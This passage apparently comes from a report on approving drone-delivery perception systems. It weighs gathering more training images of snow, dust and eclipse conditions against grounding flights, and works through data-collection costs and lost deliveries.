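The number of flights alone is a poor basis for moving to the next stage, because even a week of frequent flights in dry weather provides almost no evidence of how the system will perform in winter. The company should approve flights for each season separately and reconsider the approval when it changes the camera or retrains the detector.

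### When to collect data and when to stay on the ground

The training data in the *VLS Project Report* lacked desert backgrounds and needed more images of bad weather. Daedalean / FAA estimate that collecting a million images would take 46 hours of flight at six frames per second, and that labelling them would take 20 annotators about six weeks. A delivery team could start with far fewer, such as the 1,200 dusty images proposed earlier.

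Flight restrictions cost little at first, but the losses recur. A site that makes 500 drops a day and has snow on the ground for 40 days a year would lose 20,000 deliveries a year to a ban on drops over snow. Collecting images of people on snow is probably worthwhile there, with the ban in place until the tests are complete. If dust stops flights on three afternoons a year, staying on the ground is probably cheaper than collecting images. More images would not help in cases of sensor loss.

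An eclipse is the easiest condition to handle with an operating restriction. Astronomers can compute its path and timing years ahead, and the next total eclipse over southern Spain is on 2 August 2027. Only the minutes around totality are very dark, so a ten-minute pause would be more than long enough. The operator would have to stop departures perhaps 20 minutes earlier to bring every drone home. For a fleet of 200 drones that each make a delivery every 20 minutes, the half-hour stoppage would delay about 300 deliveries. To collect training images instead, the operator would have to send a crew into the path of an earlier eclipse for a few minutes of footage.
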